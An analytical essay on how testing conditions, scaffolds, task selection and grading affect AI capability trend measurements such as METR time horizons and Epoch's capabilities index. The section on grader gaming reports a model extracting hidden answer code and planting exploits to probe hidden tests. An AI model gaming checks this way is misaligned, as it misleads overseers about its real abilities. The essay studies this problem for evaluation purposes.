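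In the January note, Kwa reports a related concern from Tom Cunningham of METR. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, so a consistent error in those estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The same concern applies to TH2, whose longest tasks also rely on estimated human times. At 3.6 months per doubling, a year contains 3.3 doublings. If the TH2 estimates were twice the true lengths and the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates were right, a year's trend that started on the old tasks and ended on the new ones would include one doubling too many. The year would really contain 2.3 doublings, for a doubling time of 5.1 months. Random errors in individual estimates would mostly average out over many tasks, but consistently guessing too high or too low would not.

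## Testing conditions and post-training: one model, several scores

Each point on METR's chart depends on the tasks, how long they take humans, and how METR ran the model. The same model can score differently with a different prompt, scaffold or token budget, or after further post-training by its developer. Better testing conditions change the slope of the trend only if they help some models more than others.

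### One base model, from 5% to 38%

METR (2024) measured several of these effects on one underlying model, GPT-4. It compared the base model, which had learned only to predict text, with the post-trained versions that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. All three ran in the same basic scaffold on 195 tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering hard science questions. The base model succeeded 5% of the time and the June version 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size.

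METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing and editing files, and it trained a copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two scaffolds that METR adapted from public projects, AutoGPT and LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

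The measured gain from post-training is probably too large. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It also left out some groups of tasks that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo never solved, which can widen the gaps between models of about that strength. Still, METR's time-horizon series begins with language models that nobody had tuned to act as agents, so its long-run slope includes gains from both post-training and larger training runs.

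### How much the scaffold matters

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger scaffold effect. In its tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold using the same model scored 62.2%. Leading scaffolds often use more computation and include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again.

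The best scaffold for one model can work poorly for another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks that require reproducing a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The reasoning settings differed somewhat between scaffolds.

| Model | Developer's own scaffold (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
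|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 is 49 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent but one task behind it in OpenCode. GPT-5 scored 84.6% in Codex CLI, so a series that used Codex CLI throughout would show a gain of 10 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, while one that switched to CORE-Agent for GPT-5.4 would show a loss of 33 points.

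The transcripts partly explain this. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Agents often did this after giving up on the paper's own code, and in those cases they were right only about half the time. For both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, each task was solved with at least one scaffold, so the score from any single scaffold understated what the model could do. Nadgir and colleagues concluded that the effects of model and scaffold cannot be cleanly separated.

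Forecasters would benefit if stronger models depended less on their scaffolds, because the gap between measured and possible performance would then shrink over time. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered the prediction that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop; a team of planner, actor and rater; and a planner followed by an executor.

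The prediction failed. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 22, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The Claude figures exclude runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as failures reduces the differences to 14 points for Opus and 10 for Sonnet. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference.

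Changing the scaffold can also change which model scores highest, and therefore which models count as frontier models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, the predecessor of the test in the table. Both estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.58 and 0.63 to 0.95 respectively.

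### Uneven effort in METR's series

In the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for each of two models, o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran all the others in the same scaffold with at most minor changes. They wrote that good elicitation can make a very large difference and described their results as a reasonable lower bound.

The extra work may only have made up for o1's trouble using tools in the standard scaffold. If it did more, it would have little effect on the trend since 2019, whose last model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran in the standard scaffold. But it could considerably change the trend for 2024 alone. The horizon rose from 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 39 minutes for o1 in nine months, a doubling time of 3.5 months. Nobody has measured how much of o1's horizon came from the extra work, but if it was half, the doubling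 time would be 5.6 months.

METR now chooses a scaffold for each model on a small development set, then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. It still uses general scaffolds, while developers have spent far more effort on products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) tested whether those products do better, using two models on its newer task suite. Its default for Opus 4.5 was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Its default for GPT-5 was Triframe, in which copies of the model advise, propose several actions and rate them before each step.

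METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct did in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe did in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, although the difference was not significant. METR also suspected that its limit of 8 million tokens was too low for Claude Code, but raising it to 32 million barely changed the horizon.

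A person normally checks in on these products as they work, but no one does so in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a nonexistent user. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model tuned for that scaffold, and doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even one doubling would equal about four months of progress at the rate METR measured on this suite.

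The findings are compatible with the much larger gaps on other tests, because METR compared scaffolds that all suited the model reasonably well, while GPT-5.4's 44-point gap came from one that suited it badly. A tester who tries several scaffolds for each model can probably avoid the worst errors, but smaller differences that still matter for a one-year trend are hard to detect.

### Runs that game the grader

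A model can also pass a task's automatic check without doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to look for such runs, and several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide their scores. Under METR's standard method, a run in which the model cheated counts as a failure.

This rule had little effect on the trend until models began cheating often on long tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

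| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that gap equals about 20 months of progress, and it comes entirely from how METR scores one model's runs.

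None of the three treatments measures the model's ability. When a model exploits a loophole, the run does not show whether the model could have solved the task properly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore underestimate the horizon, while counting it as a success may greatly overestimate it, because finding the loophole can be much easier than doing the work. Excluding these runs removes the evidence on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

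Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A trend line through frontier models would then exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, but if cheating runs counted as successes, it would be the highest point on the chart. If newer models exploit loopholes more often than older ones, the standard rule lowers the recent end of the line and can make progress look slower.

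METR judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, partly from other benchmark scores OpenAI supplied and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model's risks, but because the judgement relies on the trend, it isn't separate evidence that the trend continued. METR also thinks the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so two testers applying the same rule could get different horizons.

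### Converting gains into training computation

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had already tried to express such gains in a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called it the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

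1. Take a model trained with computation C and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same computation C when it uses the technique.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20. The next table gives some of the other estimates. Training cost is a share of the model's original training computation, and running cost is a multiple of the cost without the technique.

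| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on SuperGLUE, less elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | more than 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
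| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.31% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. Many of the figures are lower limits, because the published data showed only that an improved small model beat some larger one. Each figure applies to one test and one family of models. The researchers did not know how the gains combine or how they change with model size, so nobody can multiply the rows to get a total. A large gain in this unit also doesn't always mean a better model overall. InstructGPT had a gain of thousands on one kind of task and no gain on others.

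Epoch AI applied the measure to reasoning models in August 2025. It fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training computation to earlier GPT models, found the computation at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by the estimate for GPT-4o. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o1's reasoning training and longer thinking had the same effect as multiplying GPT-4o's training computation by about 9. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the central estimate was a factor of about 10, with a range of 1 to 100.

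Epoch AI attributed about half of the Claude gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. This split assumes Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI considered plausible but could not confirm. The gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on the science questions. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked.

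Training computation for leading language models had been doubling every six to ten months, according to figures that Kwa and colleagues cite. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, or 20 to 33 months of that growth. This gain required little extra training computation, so a forecaster who extrapolates from training computation alone would miss it, and one who extrapolates from scores has to decide whether similar gains will continue.

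### The dating question

Prompting a model to reason step by step became a known technique in 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out. If a tester uses it on GPT-3 today and the score rises, the gain could be dated to 2020, to show what GPT-3's training had already made possible, or to 2022, to show what people could do with the model at each point in time.

METR plots each model at the date when its developer first announced it. Developers' own post-training usually gets a new date under this rule, because they publish the result as a new model. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet shares a base model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Epoch AI assumes, its gain over the older model still counts as progress in February 2025. An equal gain from an outsider's scaffold would either be plotted at the old model's date or left off the chart.

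Makers of a series can follow one of three policies, and each measures something different.

| Policy | What the trend measures | Main source of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each model as tested at its release | Combined progress in models, scaffolds and testers' skill | Some models get more elicitation than others |
| All models re-tested with today's tools | Progress in the models, including their post-training | Today's tools suit today's models |
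| Equal cost per task | Progress in what a fixed sum can buy | The result depends on whose prices and which date's prices apply |

Testing each model at release best shows what was in use at each date. A forecaster who extends a trend line through those scores assumes that scaffolds and testers will keep improving as they have so far.

Re-testing removes that assumption, but it can treat old models unfairly. GPT-2 cannot run in an agent scaffold, and METR could test only stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Claude Code and Codex have also evolved with their developers' recent models, so an older model may gain little from them. A re-tested trend could then be too steep.

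Models can also be compared at equal cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They equated this to roughly two years of progress, because the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year. After controlling for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. However, most of the scaffolds were specialised for one benchmark and may not do as well on other tasks.

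Models with equal accuracy can rank differently under a cost limit. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex and the newer GPT-5.4 at its high setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The newer model would appear as no change in an accuracy series but as a step back in a cost series.

One could also set the spending limit at what a person would charge. Kwa and colleagues assumed pay of $143.61 an hour, or about $1,150 for an eight-hour task. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human price, so this limit would allow many more attempts. Extra attempts help only if the system can tell which one is best, and METR's later experiment with four times as many tokens suggests that simply letting a run go on longer adds little.

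### A worked example

Suppose an old model has a horizon of 5 minutes and a new one, released 24 months later, has a horizon of 60 minutes. The horizon has grown 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings, so the doubling time is 6.7 months. The last column extends each trend from the new model's release to a one-month horizon (167 hours).

| Change in testing | Old model | New model | Doubling time | Time until a one-month horizon |
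|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: both as tested at release | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 6.7 months | 49 months |
| A re-test doubles only the old model's horizon | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 9.3 months | 69 months |
| A larger budget doubles only the new model's horizon | 5 minutes | 120 minutes | 5.2 months | 33 months |
| Both horizons double | 10 minutes | 120 minutes | 6.7 months | 43 months |

Re-testing with better tools might raise only the old model's score, because the testers had already used those tools with the new one. A larger token budget might raise only the new model's score, because the old one gets stuck early and spends the extra tokens repeating its mistakes. In either case, a twofold gain for one model moves the forecast by more than a year.

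The date assigned to the gain also matters. Suppose the better tools appeared 12 months after the old model, with no other model released in between. If the analyst credits the gain to the old model's release date, the horizon rises from 10 minutes to 60 over two years, which looks like steady progress with a doubling time of 9.3 months. If the analyst instead adds a new point when the tools appeared, the horizon rises from 5 minutes to 10 in the first year and from 10 to 60 in the second. The doubling time then falls from 12 months to 4.6, so the same results look like a sharp acceleration.

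### Re-testing in practice

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts of scores on SWE-bench Verified. For the first, they ran 17 models in a single simple scaffold and fitted the forecast to those results. For the second, they added the best public scores, whose scaffolds almost always differed from model to model. For both, they extended the trend in Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers, and converted the ratings into benchmark scores.

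The forecast for January 2026 was 54% based on the single scaffold and 87% based on the best public scores. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a published average of 80.8%, much closer to the higher forecast. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought the gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into scaffolds for that test.

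According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, it made major changes to the scaffold, test environments and token limits on 12 February 2026, then ran key models again. Their scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI's default graph now shows only results from after the upgrade. A forecaster who had saved the older scores and added new models' results to them would have mistaken the gains from the upgrade for progress in AI.

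*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), charts progress on a harder successor to that test, going back to GPT-4o, which is older than the benchmark. While checking its set-up, CAIS found that GPT-5.4 scored higher in Codex CLI than in a scaffold with only a command line. A plain scaffold is easy to apply to every model, but it leaves out some of what the newest models can do with tools made for them.

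Later analysts can rarely repair a series from published papers, because most papers leave out the testing conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the test date, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on.

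## Series built on other tasks and on real work

METR's curve describes software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Using it to predict the automation of other work assumes that the trend carries over. In another field, models might manage much shorter tasks at any given date, which would lower the level of the trend, or the length of the tasks they manage might grow more slowly, which would lower its slope. A lower level delays every milestone by the same amount of time, but a lower slope delays distant milestones far more than near ones.

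### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. METR used the logistic success curve from the original paper, with an added term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Many benchmarks have only an overall published score, which is not enough to estimate both a horizon and the steepness of the curve, so for those METR assumed the average steepness from its own suite.

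On science questions, mathematics contests and programming problems, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite fell in the middle of this group. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether a model can operate a computer or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that puts computer use 21 to 27 months behind, which matches the lag of about two years that METR describes. Part of the gap may come from poor tools. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of sampled failures.

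Self-driving was the exception, improving much more slowly than the other domains. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over from Tesla's software as success on a one-hour task, and found a doubling time of about 20 months. Over five years, that rate gives eightfold growth, compared with about 33,000-fold at four months per doubling. The data come largely from Tesla drivers, who might use the software only on roads it can handle. They also cover only Tesla, and METR thought Waymo, which does not publish comparable figures, was probably far ahead.

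METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the human times behind that finding are rough. For the MATH benchmark, Thomas Kwa attempted 28 questions. For the programming problems, Kwa used times remembered from practising for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. METR warns that the estimated trend is fairly sensitive to such assumptions. When it recalculated the programming horizons from overall scores alone, with the assumed steepness, they grew faster than in the main analysis.

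The choice of benchmarks may also favour fast growth, because test makers tend to pick fields where they expect progress soon. METR notes that these tests hardly cover the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Tasks that human time does not rank

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Questions about videos don't meet this condition. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although a question about a long film may be about only a few moments of it.

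SWE-Lancer is a more troubling case because it resembles METR's own tasks. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2025, using about 1,400 freelance programming jobs for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones, even though a job's price should roughly reflect the hours of work in it. Kwa wrote in the January 2026 note for METR that the reason was still unknown.

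Price may be a poor guide to hours, since freelance prices also depend on urgency and the client. If it is a good guide, then length predicts difficulty less well on paid work than on METR's tasks, and no time horizon can summarise a model's ability there. In its cross-domain study, METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The rule is sensible, but it limits the finding of exponential growth to kinds of work where length predicts difficulty well enough for the method.

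### Messy tasks and code that people review

Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original suite than on the cleaner ones but improved at about the same rate on both. This suggests that messiness lowers performance without slowing improvement. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the full range of a software engineer's work. No task in their suite requires working with other people or agents, and few penalize a single mistake.

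METR also ran a small test on real work. Three models attempted five recent problems from METR's own software, one of which was split in two to make six tasks. The staff who maintained that software graded the results as they would a colleague's code. On four of the six tasks, every model scored zero or almost zero.

The human times depended heavily on who did the work. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and o1 scored 0.875 out of 1 on it. Another took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and all three models scored zero. Those results roughly fit o1's published horizon of 39 minutes if the contractors' times are used, but by the maintainers' times, o1 did well on a five-minute task and failed completely on a 20-minute one.

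### Why automatic grading may favour newer models

Every task in METR's original suite has an automatic score, so testers can run each model many times without paying people to judge the results. Reinforcement learning also needs automatic scoring. A model attempts a problem repeatedly, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Developers can do this at large scale in mathematics and code because checking an answer costs almost nothing.

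Kwa argues in the note that developers can turn any automatically gradable task into a training problem. A benchmark of such tasks would therefore have to be more realistic than the developers' training tasks to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, which is hard to achieve.

The effect on the trend depends on when such training began. If every model had received it equally, the line would be too high but its slope would be right. However, the oldest models on METR's chart had no such training, while reasoning models from o1 onwards had a great deal. Benchmarks would then overstate the newest models most, and the line since 2024 would be steeper than progress on work that nobody can grade automatically. The messiness check does little to rule this out, because it included no models after early 2025 and even its messy tasks were scored automatically. METR says in the notes to its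 published measurements that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result rather than relying on an automatic check.

### METR's tests of judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on AI research tasks that require judgement, alongside the longer checkable tasks, on which horizons doubled every 3.6 months. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

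Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best rating was "clearly below the bar". Nobody can compare the speed of this progress with a doubling every 3.6 months, because the distance between the two ratings is unknown and neither corresponds to an amount of human time. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

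These tests therefore support the view that models are weaker on judgement than on coding, without showing whether the gap is closing.

### What OpenAI and Google record about their own work

AI companies can observe how often agents succeed on tasks that staff actually want done, which a benchmark cannot show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analysed requests that the company's researchers made to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each request succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the requests by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

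OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the report found that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take people two to four hours. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

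In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark forecasts with the companies' data on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the same models, benchmarks implied a task length 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The dates in the *AI 2027* scenario implied task lengths more than 110 times the companies' figures.

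Naam also compared the companies' internal horizons with the estimated 80% horizon of the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026, which was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratio quadruples when the benchmark horizon comes from the best model on the market instead of the companies' own models.

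Google's conclusions broadly agree with Naam's. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated.

### Whether the comparison is like with like

The benchmark and internal horizons share a name and a unit, but they measure different things.

| | METR's original suite | OpenAI's internal record (September report) |
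|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written for testing; a person has solved each one | Whatever researchers asked an agent to do |
| Human time | Mostly measured, using contractors new to the task | Estimated |
| Judge of success | Automatic score | AI classifier; uncertain outcomes left out |
| Human help | None | Common on longer tasks |

OpenAI's report does not specify whose working time it estimates. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a colleague who knows the code, dividing Naam's 33 by those factors leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times. This is only an illustration, since METR's ratio comes from a handful of problems in one piece of software.

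Human help has the opposite effect. If a researcher steps in and the task then succeeds, counting it as a success makes the agent look more capable than it would be alone, so the true gap is wider than the recorded one.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also weakly supported, because it converts scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements. METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. That is far beyond 16 hours, the longest horizon for which METR trusts its earlier suite.

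GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour horizon, under METR's standard rule for cheating, corresponds to roughly two to three hours at 80% success. That is 9 to 14 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes, rather than 33 times. The 11.3-hour horizon is also uncertain, and OpenAI's researchers may have used other models.

### Requests that nobody could complete

Requiring 80% success also widens the gap, because no agent could fulfil some real requests, for example when the data do not exist or the researcher's idea is wrong. Critics raised this point against Naam. METR, by contrast, kept only tasks that a person had solved.

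The table shows the effect for a hypothetical model. When every task is possible, the model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a success curve of METR's usual shape (β = 1). Adding impossible tasks makes a fixed share of requests fail whatever the model does.

| Share of requests that always fail | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
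| 17% | 5.3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 18% | 5.1 hours | 12 minutes |

If 18% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks to a tenth of its original length, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only about a third. If 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon. The pattern is milder in OpenAI's data, where agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, more than ten times the implied 80% horizon of 12 minutes. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon. Naam's ratio of 33 would probably be about half as large at 50% success.

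Horizons of a few minutes are imprecise for another reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that, among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes in METR's data, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's requests, a small change in ability could move an internal horizon from 5 minutes to 25.

### The gap that grew from June to October

Naam's more serious claim concerns the slope rather than the level. Naam argues that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated benchmark trends, so the gap widened.

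A constant share of impossible requests would not explain that. In the invented example, doubling the model's eight-hour horizon also doubles its 80% horizon, whichever row applies. A constant difference between contractors' and colleagues' times also cancels out.

A changing mix of requests could explain it. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If they also give a better agent harder problems of the same estimated length, the success rate at that length can stay flat while the agent improves. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to such shifts. In the table, one more percentage point of impossible requests cuts the horizon from 18 minutes to 12, which would cancel more than half of a doubling.

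The period from June to October is also short. At 3.6 months per doubling, benchmark horizons would grow about 2.2-fold in that time, which is a small change to detect in a measure this unstable.

But slower progress on real work is also possible, and the argument about automatic grading predicts it. OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by saving a fixed sample of past requests, running each new model on it, and having the same people judge the results.

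### The reply for the benchmark series

METR has a good answer to doubts about the level of its horizons. It says its horizons describe what a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could do, and that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a 33-fold gap is within that range. Naam, who argues that automatic grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, also credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

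Kwa's January note says that the slope was always the more important number, and the slope stays about the same under many changes of method. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of human times, for instance, barely changed the doubling time. But it used the same METR tasks, so it cannot show that the slope is the same for requests inside a company. The cross-domain study is better evidence on that point, but most of its domains are also automatically graded tests.

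Forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI system can take over depend on the horizon's level as well as its growth rate. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on the benchmark but grow at the same rate, every milestone arrives five doublings late, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Slower growth on real work would matter more. Starting from 12 minutes, an 80% horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 9.7 doublings away, which would take just under three years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost six years at half that speed.

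## Epoch's index, which joins dozens of benchmarks

Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from models' existing scores on tests of programming, mathematics, science, reading and computer use, so unlike METR's series, it doesn't require data on how long tasks take people.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores. On that scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and the pace seems to have nearly doubled in spring 2024.

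### How a model gets a score on tests it never took

Each model has one unknown, its capability, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope. Fixing the scale leaves 253 unknowns to estimate. The average model has scores on about seven of the 38 benchmarks, so four-fifths of the possible scores are missing.

Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together until the logistic curve's predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Their paper used WinoGrande to set the scale, but Epoch AI's current index sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

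Epoch AI's *Methodology* page uses two equally difficult benchmarks as an example. WeirdML tests whether a model can write code for unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model whose only result was 72% on ARC-AGI would get an ECI of 150, as would one whose only result was 59% on WeirdML. In practice, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% and estimates the capability that best fits all of a model's scores.

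Steep benchmarks place a model more precisely, but over a narrower range of ECI. When a model scores near 50%, an error of five percentage points shifts its estimated ECI by about 1 point on ARC-AGI and by 2.5 points on WeirdML. A model's expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 20% to 80% within about 13 points of ECI, which the best models now gain in about a year, while the same rise on WeirdML takes about 35 points.

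Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer benchmark scores, because those models do little to link the tests. When they relaxed this rule, more models came out implausibly strong or weak. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted scores explained 71% of the variation in the real ones on average, and on those with more than 40 they explained 81%.

### Weak links to the models before 2023

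Few models have scores on both the tests from before 2023 and the later ones. If two generations of models shared no benchmark, an analyst could move the whole older generation up or down the scale without worsening the fit to any score.

Ho and colleagues therefore left the data from before 2023, about 100 scores, out of their main analysis. When they included it, the frontier's growth rate fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. On the refitted scale, GPT-4 was about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 was about one unit above GPT-4. To many users, the first step had seemed larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, but also that the estimates for the early models are especially unreliable.

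Epoch AI later extended the index back to December 2021 and published a confidence interval for each model.

| Model | Release | ECI | Confidence interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 138.1 to 143.5 | 5 |
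| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150.3 | 148.8 to 152.0 | 3 |

The interval for Gopher is as wide as three years of progress at the pace Epoch AI estimated for that period. Part of the width comes from how Epoch AI sets the scale, because the two fixed models have no uncertainty by definition and Gopher is far below both. In its summary of the results, Epoch AI urged caution with any estimate from before 2023.

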